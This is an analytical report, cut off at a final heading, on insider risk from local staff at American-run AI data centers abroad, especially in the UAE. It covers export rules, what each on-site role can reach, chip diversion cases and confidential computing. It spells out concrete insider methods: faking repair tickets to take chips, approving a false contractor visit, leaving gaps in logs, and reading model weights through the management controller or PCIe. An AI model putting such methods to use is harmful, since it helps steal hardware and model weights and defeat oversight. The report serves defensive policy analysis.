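# Local staff and insider risk in US-operated AI data centers abroad

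## Who owns, runs and staffs an American data center abroad

An AI data center is a building full of servers that train AI models or run them for customers. American cloud and AI companies operate them in many other countries to be near customers, to get cheap power and land, and to satisfy governments that want the servers on their own soil. The host state is the country where the data center is located, including its police and intelligence services. Local staff are the guards, technicians, contractors and managers who work in the data center and live in the host state, regardless of their citizenship or who pays them. They answer to local courts and police even when their employer is based in Seattle or San Francisco. An insider is a person with authorized access who misuses it, whether by choice, for money or under pressure.

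Among other things, an insider could help a government get chips it lacks, the specialized processors that do the arithmetic for AI models. Most come from the American company Nvidia, and the United States restricts their export, mainly to keep them from China. A government subject to these restrictions may want the hardware itself, or it may be content with time on the hardware, which a front company can rent over a network without anyone moving a server.

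Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Whoever copies them can run the model on other machines without having paid to train it and without the developer's limits on its use. Logs record who entered the building, who used the machines and what ran on them. An intelligence service could use them to learn which ministries, banks or laboratories use a site, and when. It might also want to alter them, since the operator and the US government rely on logs to show that no forbidden customer gained access.

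### Building, chips, servers, people

Different companies may own a data center's building, own its chips, operate its servers and employ the people on site. Press reports often call a site "OpenAI's data center" or "Microsoft's data center", which doesn't show which of these roles the named company has. The operator runs the servers day to day. It installs the software, opens and closes customers' accounts and deals with faults. It may rent the building, run chips that another company bought, and use a contractor to guard the site.

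Stargate UAE, in Abu Dhabi, is the best-known case. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, announced it on May 22, 2025 together with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank. Under the plan in SoftBank Group's *Global Tech Alliance Launches Stargate UAE* (2025), G42 builds the site and OpenAI and Oracle operate it. G42 also pays for the construction, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center*. The partners do not appear to have said publicly who owns the chips or who employs the staff.

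G42 built the Stargate UAE site. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan controls the company and is also the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report. If an American operator there worried about pressure from the host state, Sheikh Tahnoun would be part of that worry.

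The cluster is planned to reach 1 gigawatt, within a 5-gigawatt campus. At full capacity, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to an estimate that Zanon (2026) reports in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*. The partners promised the first 200 megawatts for 2026. By early October, El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* had described that phase as almost finished, but by mid-November no public announcement seems to have confirmed that it was running.

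The 200-megawatt first phase alone could hold roughly 70,000 to 100,000 chips, based on two published estimates. Lennart Heim of the Rand Corporation, a think tank, estimated that the full campus could support up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips, according to The National's *Trump AI diplomacy* (2025). Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), a critical analysis of US policy, equates 35,000 chips of the same Blackwell generation with 100 megawatts.

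Six people told Reuters that the UAE was revising the project after Iran's attacks on the Gulf in 2026, which damaged Amazon data centers among other targets. Four of them expected a network of data centers across the country instead of one campus, and officials were considering air defenses and underground halls. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned. If the project is spread out, each new location will need guards and technicians, and Emiratis would presumably control any interceptors and jamming equipment around it.

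Microsoft's sites divide these roles differently. Microsoft obtained US export licenses in its own name, and by November 2025 it had built up the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s in the UAE, with each newer chip counted as several A100s. This is the firmest public figure for American-run AI capacity already in the country, though it is a year old. Licenses issued in September 2025 allowed the company to ship the equivalent of 60,400 more, according to The New Arab's *Microsoft unveils $15.2 billion AI investments in UAE*. For its next buildings, Microsoft chose Khazna Data Centers, a G42 subsidiary, which is to deliver 200 megawatts of additional capacity, the first of it before the end of 2026, Zawya reported. Khazna provides the buildings, while Microsoft supplies the chips and runs the cloud service. Here too, it is not clear from what the companies have published who employs the on-site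 staff.

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said the company uses its chips in the UAE to give customers access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Unless Microsoft forwards customers' requests to servers elsewhere, copies of some valuable model weights are already on machines in the UAE.

The fourth question, who the workers are and who employs them, gets the least attention in public documents. Just Security describes the UAE's labor market as migration-based and cites an estimate that only about 15% of the UAE's AI talent studied in the country, compared with more than 50% in Saudi Arabia and nearly 70% in the United States. The estimate covers AI specialists and may not hold for guards or electricians, but it suggests that many of the local staff will be third-country nationals, who are citizens of neither the host state nor the United States.

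### The official case for American operation

The Trump administration responded to worries about the Gulf by saying that Americans would be in charge. On May 15, 2025, when the two presidents unveiled the campus, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American companies will operate the data centers" and sell American-managed cloud services across the region. In a post on X quoted by The National, he also said the US would authorize an advanced data center "in the UAE or abroad" only if it worked with operators and cloud providers that the US government had approved. His examples were Google, Microsoft, Oracle, xAI, OpenAI and Amazon Web Services.

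The US Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), which also carries Lutnick's remark, says the campus is to be "operated in partnership with several US companies". That wording leaves room for a good deal of Emirati operation. The release also says the computing power is reserved for large American cloud companies and approved providers, and the two governments undertook to tighten checks on customers' identity.

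An American operator decides who gets an account and holds the administrators' passwords, and US authorities can punish it at home if it breaks the rules. This is a reasonable defense against a Chinese company that wants to rent chips under a false name. It also helps against theft of the hardware, although David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, thought that risk was small because AI servers are "not like diamonds smuggled in a briefcase". He proposed a security agreement and a policy of "trust but verify".

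The argument from size applies to chips but not to weights or logs, which are data. The House Select Committee on China addressed the problem more directly in a letter to Lutnick: "Even U.S.-owned data centers overseas must be protected from compromise." The committee feared that China might use its historic ties to the UAE to gain access to American computing power, "either through influence or more aggressive means". Such influence works on people, and American ownership of a server does not change which people have physical access to it.

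### From licenses with conditions to standing approval

For some time the US government could set security terms site by site, because each large shipment of chips to the Gulf needed an export license. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. According to the department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, both approvals were conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The statement does not list these requirements, so outsiders cannot tell whether they dealt with staff. Microsoft's licenses also came with conditions on cybersecurity and national security, and Smith mentioned physical security too in Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access*.

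In July 2026 the Commerce Department replaced much of this for the UAE. Its new rule, Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, took effect on July 10 and moved the country into Country Group A:5, the export-control category of close American partners. The rule did not open the UAE to everyone. Advanced AI chips still need a license there unless the final recipient and every end user of the hardware are on an approved list. The list has three parts:

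- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors.
- G42 and its cloud company Core42.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

Other companies can apply, and the Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The approval of G42 and Core42 expires on April 6, 2027, unless they become US companies or the Commerce Department renews it.

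The rule sets no conditions on staffing, such as vetting, escorts or nationality restrictions for people with access to the servers. The department has set personnel terms before, though, in its guidelines for validated end users, which are data center operators it approves in advance to receive controlled chips. The rule also does not require an American operator. An Emirati ministry may receive the chips and run them itself, which is hard to reconcile with Lutnick's promise of the previous year.

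Only one passage in the rule concerns people, and it loosens a restriction. US law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign person as an export to that person's country, a "deemed export". For the UAE agencies and the eight American companies, the rule extends a license exception called Strategic Trade Authorization to such releases when the person is a UAE national and the exception's other terms are met. The passage does not cover third-country nationals, so the ordinary rules still apply to them. The same exception lets the American companies bring in security equipment such as thermal imaging cameras, which is somewhat useful against intruders but less so against a technician with a valid badge.

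According to Just Security, G42 can now buy chips and host leading AI models "without the security conditions" of the earlier shipments, and the limits that US licenses had placed on remote Chinese use are gone too. Only a "first batch" had reached G42 under the older terms. The Commerce Department still keeps an export control officer in the UAE, and its restrictions on dangerous uses and users still apply to approved companies. But the officer monitors trade for diverted goods, not data centers for copied files or altered logs. I think the critics are right that the government gave up its most direct means of control over staffing, however much it had used it.

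Nobody outside the two governments knows what "become US companies" means. Export-control specialists told EnterpriseAM, a business news service, in early November 2026 that they had never seen such language before. It could mean incorporation in an American state, the sale of a majority stake, or a separate board for the sensitive parts of the business. G42 has held exploratory talks about a majority sale. An American G42 would come under US law, including warrants for data it stores abroad. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, thinks this would ruin its appeal to customers who want computing power beyond Washington's reach. The change would not move technicians out of the UAE, so Emirati law would still apply to the people working in the data center.

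### Saudi Arabia and India

Saudi Arabia started with the same 35,000 chips as the UAE but is now less favored. June Park of Singapore Management University told EnterpriseAM that Humain holds a license that Washington can revoke for a particular product or user, while the UAE has a standing status. This gives the US government more leverage over staffing in Saudi Arabia, because it can still attach conditions to each approval there if it chooses to.

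In India the American role can be even smaller. G42, an Emirati company, signed an agreement to deploy a supercomputer there with chips from the American company Cerebras, according to *India-UAE pact challenges dominance of American tech giants* (Ghosh, 2026). G42 leads the project, and the people on site will live under Indian jurisdiction. India has been in Country Group A:5 since 2018, and the Commerce Department says it does not currently enforce its worldwide license requirement for advanced chips in that group, apart from the special terms for the UAE and for companies with parents in China and other arms-embargoed countries.

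### Who keeps the host state out?

States have occasionally agreed to stay out of a data center on their own territory. Estonia keeps copies of core government databases in a Luxembourg facility that Luxembourg's officials may not enter without Estonian approval. Neither the May 2025 announcement nor the July 2026 rule contains such a promise from the UAE. Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, the UAE government's head of cyber security, took nearly the opposite position in November 2026. He said that data centers "have to be secured as sovereign assets" and that protection must extend to every vendor with remote access (Khaleej Times, *UAE’s AI build-out depends on a united approach*, 2026). That is a normal thing for a government to want, but it means that the host state expects to take part in securing the building, and at some sites the vendor with remote access will be the American operator.

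An American company can hold the passwords to a data center in Abu Dhabi from another continent, but someone on site has to open the door, replace failed parts and sign in visitors. If local staff do that work, what does American operation secure?

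## The jobs on site and what each can reach

Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services (AWS) publish descriptions, written for customers and auditors, of how people get into their data centers and what they may do inside. These descriptions give the rules but don't show how well people follow them, or whether a site in Abu Dhabi differs from one in Virginia.

Some evidence suggests that Gulf sites follow the same pattern. *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a visit by American policy researchers to a G42 and Microsoft data center in the UAE in late 2024. Company representatives told the researchers that the site's security controls matched typical US commercial standards, and the researchers found no evidence to the contrary. They left open whether commercial controls would hold against a state.

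### Before the servers arrive

Construction crews usually work for a building contractor and its subcontractors, and the site's developer hires the contractor. G42 is the developer at Stargate UAE, and its subsidiary Khazna is developing Microsoft's next buildings. The crews are large, and most workers leave before the first chip arrives and so have nothing to steal or copy. But they could build in a microphone in a meeting room, a spare cable duct that leads outside, or a door sensor that never sends a signal.

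Operators can make up for part of this by fitting their own equipment afterwards, though that doesn't address wiring inside the walls. When Google rents space in another company's data center, it runs its own biometric readers, cameras and metal detectors, separate from the landlord's. Someone who had tampered with the landlord's cameras would still appear on Google's.

G42 representatives told CSIS that the company had scrapped $1.7 billion to $2 billion worth of Chinese hardware, including Huawei equipment, and Microsoft officials said their own staff had watched workers remove Huawei equipment from G42's facilities. In Abu Dhabi, construction will continue after the first hall opens. If the campus grows as planned, building crews will work near running servers for years, and guards will have to keep the crews away from them.

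### Guards, badges and keys

Guards often work for a security contractor that follows the operator's instructions. At Microsoft's sites they undergo background checks and staff a control room around the clock, with a supervisor always on duty. They watch the camera feeds, answer door and fire alarms, and patrol the grounds. The control room holds the temporary badges, which staff count at the start and end of each shift. It also holds the physical keys, in an electronic cabinet that opens only with a guard's badge and PIN. Everyone entering or leaving the server floor goes through a full-body metal screening.

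Guards can let a person in, let a bag through unchecked, or tell an outsider when the hall is empty, but their access doesn't give them a customer's password or a reason to open a server. They can also influence the record of an incident, because the security team writes both the report and the analysis of its cause. A guard on patrol may well be alone, and Microsoft's rules do not require a second one. At some companies, people outside the building also monitor it. AWS's *Data Center Controls* describes global security centers that immediately receive the alarms from server-room doors, so a guard who ignored a forced door would have to explain it to colleagues elsewhere.

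There are fewer badge system administrators than guards, but they have more power. A guard can open a door once for a stranger, while an administrator can give the stranger's badge permission to open it every night, and the log will then show a valid badge at a permitted door.

### Power, cooling and the server floor

At Microsoft, the Critical Environment team maintains the building's electrical and mechanical equipment, and the Site Services team repairs the servers and network devices. In a rented building, the landlord's engineers would probably do much of the electrical and mechanical work. At Khazna's sites, those engineers would work for a company that Sheikh Tahnoun controls.

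Power and cooling engineers have no need to open a server, but they could stop all of them. AWS builds its power systems with full redundancy so that engineers can maintain any part without interrupting the servers. Throwing a single switch should therefore do little damage. An engineer who can change settings in the building management system, the software that oversees power and cooling, could do more damage, for instance by letting the hall heat up until the machines shut themselves off. AWS also shifts customers' traffic to other sites when one fails, but this works only if those sites have room, and for a cluster as large as Stargate UAE there may be no spare capacity of the same kind.

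Server technicians have the widest physical access of anyone on site. They open machines and replace boards and drives. Some work for the operator and others for contractors; AWS's *Nitro System security in context* mentions both among the people who get access. Operators keep the number of people with access low. Having employees who have never set foot on the server floor is fairly typical for such facilities, according to the trade publication ServeTheHome, and only about one percent of Google's staff get to visit a data center.

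Google (2024) plans for an attacker who already has permission to be on the data center floor. In a conventional data center, anyone on the floor can walk up to a machine and plug a USB stick with malware into an open port. Google removes or disables ports, puts some racks in locked enclosures with alarms, and sets its machines to send a signal when opened. If a rack-door alarm and a signal from an opened machine arrive together, software can wipe sensitive data from the work running there, move that work to other machines and cut the rack off from the network.

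An ordinary repair would set off the same signals, so the system needs a record that this technician is supposed to open this machine now. That record is presumably a repair ticket. At Google's sites, employees in a control room check the tickets and authorize the repairs. A technician who could both report a fault and get the repair approved could choose which machine to open. Whether the technician could then read the model on it would depend largely on encryption.

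Microsoft monitors the front and back of every rack with cameras and requires visitors to have an escort. Its published rules do not say that technicians with their own badges need a colleague with them when they replace a part, so technicians probably do many repairs alone, on camera.

The same technicians often handle both servers and network devices, as Microsoft's Site Services team does. They could attach a device to a cable and record its traffic, but AWS and its competitors can encrypt that traffic, which makes a recording of little use without the keys. Unplugging the cable may be the greater danger. Microsoft's systems are in data centers geographically separate from the people who operate them, according to its *Identity and access management overview*. If a technician cut every outside link, the American administrators could no longer see or control the servers, which would still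 be running within reach of local staff.

### Visitors, deliveries and disposal

Equipment makers send their own engineers, or those of a regional service partner, when local technicians can't fix a fault. At Microsoft's sites, these visitors sign a non-disclosure agreement, get advance approval from site management, and show identification at the door. Their badge reads "Escort Only" and does not unlock anything. An escort stays with them and reviews what they do, and control room staff watch them on camera.

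Microsoft also forbids visitors to take photographs or plug a phone into anything. Maintenance equipment needs separate approval, but the rules have to allow it because visiting engineers need to connect diagnostic devices to expensive machines. An escort can more easily see which machine an engineer is working on than what the device is doing.

Warehouse staff receive the hardware, check each delivery against its ticket and scan it into the inventory. Every server gets a tag and a named owner. When hardware is retired, outside companies do much of the work. Microsoft contracts with approved shippers and with a vendor that destroys equipment, some of it on site. Two members of the data center's operations team must supervise when storage media such as hard drives leave the secure area. AWS does not let storage media leave its data centers until staff have destroyed them or erased them to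 a US government standard.

Warehouse and disposal workers handle chips and drives directly, often when the hardware is no longer connected to a system that could report its location. They also keep the records of where each item went.

Cleaners usually work for a facilities contractor. Microsoft's rules require them to have either an escort or a badge limited to particular rooms and times. A cleaner can do little alone if the racks are locked, but if they are open, plugging a device into a port takes a few seconds. Nobody is surprised to see a cleaner in the hall at night.

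### Analysts, managers and lawyers

Local security analysts read the records from doors, cameras and machines and decide which alarms matter. They usually work for the operator or a contracted security company, and only one may be on duty at night. Without touching a server, an analyst could mark a real alarm as false or tell someone outside which alarms get attention. If the company also sends the alarms to a center abroad, the analyst's decision is not final.

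Managers have the most authority over who gets in. At Microsoft, one team, Datacenter Management, approves access requests and visitors, chooses who may escort them, and receives the guards' reports on security events and entry logs. The same team audits the access list every quarter.

Suppose the host state's intelligence service persuades one manager to admit a specialist as a cooling contractor. The manager approves a request that gives a plausible business reason. The guards verify the specialist's identity and issue a badge, the badge readers accept it, and the cameras record a contractor in a room where one is expected. Every later check passes because it compares the visit with the approved request, and the false statement is in that request. The same manager may also be the reviewer at the quarterly audit.

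AWS spreads some of this authority. According to AWS's *Perimeter Layer*, specially designated staff, including an area access manager, review each request. When someone's employment ends in Amazon's personnel system, their access ends automatically. This prevents a former employee from getting in with an old badge, but it would not stop the cooling contractor, whose paperwork is in order.

Local lawyers, who work for the operator's subsidiary or for an outside firm, have no reason to be on the server floor. But they receive court orders and police requests for records, and their advice influences what the company hands over and how much headquarters hears about it.

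### What each role can reach

In the table, "direct" means people in a role can reach an item in their normal work. "Indirect" means they need another person's help or a lapse in the rules, or they can give somebody else access. For weights, "direct" means handling the machine or drive that holds them, whether or not the person could read the weights. The ratings are judgments based on the operators' published rules, and a particular site may differ.

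| Role | Chips | Weights | Logs | Shutting the site down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction crews | Indirect | Indirect | Indirect | Indirect |
| Guards | Indirect | Indirect | Direct (entry records) | Indirect |
| Badge-system staff | Indirect | Indirect | Direct (entry records) | None |
| Power and cooling engineers | Indirect | None | Indirect | Direct |
| Server technicians | Direct | Direct | Indirect | Direct, a few racks at a time |
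| Network technicians | Indirect | Indirect | Indirect | Direct, by cutting connections |
| Visiting engineers | Direct, with an escort | Direct, with an escort | Indirect | Indirect |
| Warehouse and disposal staff | Direct | Direct (old drives) | Direct (inventory) | None |
| Cleaners | Indirect | Indirect | None | Indirect |
| Security analysts | Indirect | None | Direct | None |
| Managers | Indirect | Indirect | Direct (approvals) | Direct, by order |
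| Lawyers | None | None | Indirect | Indirect |

No single role has direct access to everything. A host intelligence service that wanted to take hardware and hide the loss would do best with two people, a technician and someone who keeps records. A manager could be more useful than either, because a manager can choose who fills both jobs.

### Why operators cannot empty the building

Cloud companies have already moved much of the work off site. Microsoft says its engineers have no standing access to customers' data and must request temporary access when they need it to fix a fault. Since these requests go over a network, the people in the building have little need for an administrator's password. Software also handles many faults without anyone visiting the machine. It can restart a failed program, or move the work to a healthy server and leave the broken one to be repaired later.

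Someone still has to replace broken hardware, and in a large hall even rare faults add up. If, for illustration, 1% of 100,000 chips needed a technician's visit each year, that would mean 1,000 visits, or nearly three a day. Faults in drives, power supplies, cables and pumps would add more. A company could let broken machines accumulate and have a visiting team repair them in batches. Fewer people would then have regular access, but expensive chips would sit idle between visits.

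Other jobs cannot be batched. People must respond to a water leak, a fire or an intruder within minutes. Someone must receive new servers when trucks deliver them. The host state's fire inspectors and electricity officials will expect someone with the authority to let them in.

The UAE's labor market depends on migration, so most of the guards, cleaners, electricians and technicians at a data center there are likely to be third-country nationals, and their right to stay may depend on their job. The UAE and Saudi Arabia also require many private companies to employ a quota of citizens. Whether a quota applies to a particular data center depends on factors such as its size and where the company is registered.

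Host-state citizens hired under a quota probably work more often in offices than on night shifts in a server hall. If so, quotas would tend to put them in management, compliance and personnel jobs, which have less contact with the hardware but more influence over access lists and records. An operator that brought in American technicians could still have a local manager approving their badges.

Growth will make careful hiring harder. In late 2024, G42 wanted to build 10 to 100 times the data center capacity in its agreement with Microsoft, according to CSIS. New sites will compete for the same experienced technicians and electricians, and an operator that has promised customers an opening date will find it harder to reject a candidate over a doubtful reference.

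### Taking chips and faking the count

A technician could steal a single chip on its circuit board during a repair. The board is smaller than a full server, which David Sacks rightly said nobody will carry out in a briefcase. The technician would report a working part as faulty, install a spare and send the original to disposal, where a colleague would sell it instead of destroying it. The inventory would then show only that a failed chip had been replaced.

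Microsoft's rules make it difficult to smuggle out components. The system's owner must authorize the removal of any component, a ticket records it, and staff inspect what leaves. But the strictest rules that Microsoft and AWS publish are for storage media, because drives hold customers' data. A processor's working memory loses its contents without power, so a failed chip may leave under the ordinary rules for equipment, even though chips are much more attractive to smugglers than drives. An operator could close this gap by supervising the destruction of failed chips as closely as it does the destruction of drives, or by testing a sample of the chips before they leave to confirm that they have failed.

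Theft of this kind would be slow. Smugglers can get far more hardware by ordering whole servers for a false customer, but they must then convince inspectors that the servers are still where they should be. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three men over such a scheme, described in the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. Two of them worked for an American server maker, widely believed to be Super Micro Computer. According to the indictment, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 while claiming to be their end user, and a logistics firm repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China.

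The defendants allegedly set up thousands of dummies, nonworking physical copies of the servers, to pass inspections. The manufacturer's own auditors saw some of these in a rented warehouse in August 2025. Later the group prepared dummies for an inspection by the US Commerce Department. According to the indictment, the warehouse's surveillance cameras filmed one defendant and a broker using a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers and move them between boxes and machines.

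Ting-Wei Sun, the broker known as the group's "fixer", pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and conspiracy to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The indictment had accused him of lying to a Commerce Department officer during an inspection in December 2025. Super Micro's co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw has pleaded not guilty and the third man is a fugitive, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. Liaw's trial was due to begin on November 2, but Patel (2026) reported in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* that it had moved to March 2027. Super Micro is not a defendant, and the charges against Liaw and the third man remain allegations.

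The same trick would be harder in a working data center than in a warehouse, because a dummy server would have to do its work as well as look right. Google also uses device attestation, where the hardware supports it, to keep unauthorized machines from joining the system. An American operator watching from abroad would notice if a thousand servers stopped responding. It would have much less information about servers still in their crates or machines that local staff have listed as broken. Where an Emirati ministry runs its own chips, as the July 2026 rule allows, an American inspector might see only what the ministry's staff chose to show.

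A case in Taiwan shows how much depends on the people who vouch for a site. In August 2026 prosecutors there indicted nine people, including employees of Nvidia's and Super Micro's local subsidiaries, most of them over an order for 130 AI servers. The buyer had declared that the servers would stay in a rented facility in Taiwan. Customers in China received 74 of them and customs officers stopped the other 56, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan indicts nine over alleged illegal export of AI servers to China*.

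Inspectors had visited the facility in September 2025 and found a functioning data center without the racks, power or bandwidth to run 130 such servers, but the sale went ahead. According to prosecutors, as summarized in Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs*, the buyer had shown a price quotation in place of a lease. They also say that a sales manager at Nvidia Taiwan emailed headquarters that the inspection was complete, and that a Super Micro manager who learned where the servers were going took a share of the commissions and kept quiet. If this is what happened, the inspection found the problem, but insiders at the vendors kept the finding from stopping the sale.

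One defendant worked for the company that owned the server facility. The Taiwanese newspaper report *涉轉賣高階伺服器案…法院昨開庭 被告否認犯罪、檢控隱匿* (UDN) says he denies any crime and told the court that his employer was like a landlord and that customers in the industry often move their servers. The court has not ruled on his claims. His description fits many arrangements in which one company provides the building and another brings the chips, as Khazna and Microsoft do. The landlord's guards and warehouse workers may be the first to see a truck leave with servers, and they may have no duty to tell the chips' owner or the US government unless their contract says otherwise.

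Local law also limits the prosecution an operator can expect after a theft. Taiwan has no law specifically against exporting advanced AI chips to China, so its prosecutors turned to charges such as forgery and breach of trust, according to IBTimes UK's *Nvidia's Most Advanced AI Servers Reached China Despite US Export Controls*. In the Gulf, too, the host state's prosecutors would decide whether to charge a technician who helped divert American chips, and they would have a conflict of interest if the technician was acting on that state's behalf.

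### Altering the records

The simplest way to falsify an entry log is to record false information when the entry is made. A guard can sign in a visitor under another name, or a manager can approve a repair that nobody needs. Changing the record later is harder if a copy is already stored off site. AWS's global security centers manage and monitor access to its sites, so local staff could not count on erasing a visit, though they could still give a false reason for it.

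Video can disprove a false entry only while the recording exists. Microsoft keeps its recordings for at least 90 days "unless local law dictates otherwise", so the host state can change how long the evidence lasts. Microsoft also reviews its access list roughly every 90 days, so by the time a reviewer becomes suspicious of someone on the list, the footage of that person's first visits may be gone.

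Local staff mostly cannot reach the records of who used the machines and what they ran, as long as administrators in another country control the software. Their best chance is to create a gap in those records. A technician could take a server off the operator's network, report that it is waiting for parts, and let someone else use it meanwhile. One server would be little use for training a large model, but it could run a smaller one.

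The building's electrical readings could reveal a working server that has been reported as broken, because a broken server should not be drawing full power. Someone would have to compare the readings with the repair tickets, and in a rented building the landlord's engineers may take the readings. An operator that wanted an independent check could meter its own racks.

Outside auditors provide some protection. In its description of the area where it keeps its servers, AWS says that auditors test the company on more than 2,600 requirements over the year, and that on site they may watch camera feeds, interview employees about how they dispose of drives, and examine the devices that control the doors. These audits are good at finding a broken lock or a missing signature, but they are less likely to catch a visit that a manager approved on false grounds, because its paperwork has all the required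 signatures.

False entries are easier to spot when people with different employers keep separate records of the same event. In a building Google rents, its cameras and the landlord's should show the same visitors, so a false entry in one system would not match the other. To falsify both, a host intelligence service would need help from staff at both companies. In the UAE it could ask both, since all of them live there.

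## Whether a person who can touch a server can copy the model on it

Whether a person with physical access to a server can copy a usable model depends on where the weights are at the time and who holds the encryption key. A technician who steals the drive that stores the model gets nothing usable if the data is encrypted and they don't have the key. Opening the server while it runs the model may yield far more, because a computer has to decrypt the weights before it can calculate with them.

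### From the network to the chip

Weights usually reach a site over an encrypted network connection. Only the sending and receiving machines hold the key, and nobody can read the data in transit without it.

The server then writes the weights to a drive, which cloud operators normally also encrypt. The key may be stored in a key-management service that the operator or its customer runs, possibly in another country, or in a security chip inside the server. Either way, a disposal worker who keeps an old drive has only ciphertext. Someone who steals the whole server might get both the drive and the key if the server unlocks its own drive when it starts.

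To run the model, the server decrypts the weights and loads them into its main memory, then sends them to the memory of its AI chips (GPUs) over PCIe, the connection between the GPUs and the central processor (CPU). An ordinary server leaves the weights unencrypted throughout this process. Asad and Grunseid (2026) write in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that anyone who controls the server's operating system or has physical access to the server can read them. Both work for Confidential.ai, a company whose business is preventing such access, but academic work supports their claim. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) cite earlier experiments in which researchers reconstructed AI models by eavesdropping on a machine's memory and PCIe connections.

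Server technicians and visiting engineers come closest to the weights at this stage, and they don't always have to open the case. Server motherboards normally carry a small second computer, the baseboard management controller, which technicians use for repairs and updates. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that technicians can get full access to everything in the machine through this controller.

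### Proving what a machine is running

Confidential computing covers the stretch that ordinary encryption leaves open. It is a set of hardware features that keep data encrypted or isolated from the machine's operator during processing. On a server with Nvidia GPUs it works like this:

1. The CPU creates an isolated environment, a "confidential virtual machine", and encrypts its memory with a key that the operator's own software never receives. Intel's version is called TDX and AMD's is called SEV-SNP.
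2. The GPU starts in a confidential mode. Software inside the isolated environment agrees on a secret key with the GPU, and the two encrypt what they send each other.
3. The CPU and the GPU each produce an attestation report, a signed statement of what the hardware is and what software it has loaded. The GPU's signature goes back to an identity that Nvidia burned into that particular chip in the factory.
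4. The model's developer checks the signatures against the manufacturers' certificates and compares the software with the version it expects.
5. Only then does the developer send the key to the weights, over an encrypted connection that ends inside the isolated environment.

Nobody on site needs the key. If a technician loads altered software that would copy the weights out, the attestation report changes and the developer can withhold the key. The report also shows whether someone has switched the protection off.

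Nvidia designed the system to protect against an attacker who may control the operating system, replace the GPU's firmware or pull the GPU out of the server, according to the threat model that Gu and colleagues describe. In confidential mode, the management controller gives only basic health readings, and the GPU's debugging port is off. A reset destroys the GPU's keys, so a technician who steals a GPU gets valuable hardware but not the model. The protection does not stop a technician from cutting the power.

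Lost speed used to be an argument against confidential mode. In paired tests on one server with eight Blackwell GPUs, Asad and Grunseid found that it slowed the serving of models by about 1% to 3% when they configured the software well. Poor configurations slowed it by 30% to 40%, and an operator that saw such a slowdown in its first trial might well give up. Asad and Grunseid measured only the slowdown and assumed that the protection itself worked.

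### What current chips leave exposed

The weights are unencrypted in the GPU's memory while the model runs. Gu and colleagues explain that the GPU needs plain data to work on, which is more convincing than Asad and Grunseid's description of the weights as encrypted even there. On the large data center GPUs, the memory sits in the same sealed package as the processor. Reading it directly would mean opening the package and probing the connections inside, with a high chance of destroying the chip. Nvidia does not promise protection against such attacks, and a technician could hardly carry one out during a repair.

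The connections between GPUs matter more, because a large model has to be spread over several of them. On the Hopper generation, Nvidia's first with a confidential mode, traffic over NVLink, the fast link between GPUs, is unencrypted. According to a reply in the Nvidia developer forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a physical attacker could compromise this traffic, but equipment to decode Nvidia's proprietary format may be hard to get. That difficulty is less protection against an intelligence service than against a thief. Blackwell, the next generation, also encrypts NVLink traffic, for up to eight GPUs in one isolated environment.

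| Where the weights are | Ordinary server | With confidential computing | Local staff who come near |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network cable | Normally encrypted | Encrypted | Network technicians |
| Drive | Normally encrypted | Encrypted; developer can hold the key | Server technicians, warehouse and disposal staff |
| CPU memory | Readable | Encrypted, with the weakness described below | Server technicians, visiting engineers |
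| PCIe | Readable | Encrypted | Server technicians, visiting engineers |
| NVLink | Readable | Readable on Hopper, encrypted on Blackwell | Server technicians, visiting engineers |
| GPU memory | Readable | Plain, but inside the sealed package | Server technicians, visiting engineers |

How much of this applies in the Gulf depends on which chips the data centers there use. Microsoft's capacity in the UAE is public only as a number of A100 equivalents, and any actual A100s there predate Hopper and have no confidential mode. The Commerce Department counted its November 2025 approvals for G42 and Humain in GB300s, a Blackwell product that normally uses Nvidia's own Grace CPU. Nertney and Mandakolathur list only Intel and AMD processors as suitable for the confidential mode, so GB300 systems seem to fall outside the arrangement they describe.

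Nvidia's next-generation system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, is supposed to go further. According to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, the cabinet-sized system protects 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the links between them as a single unit. The company says it is in full production. Outsiders have had trouble checking such claims before. Gu and colleagues had to piece together how the Hopper version works from patents, intercepted messages and the parts of the code that Nvidia publishes.

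It is also not publicly clear whether the models that Microsoft serves from the UAE run in confidential mode at all.

### The physical attacks of 2025

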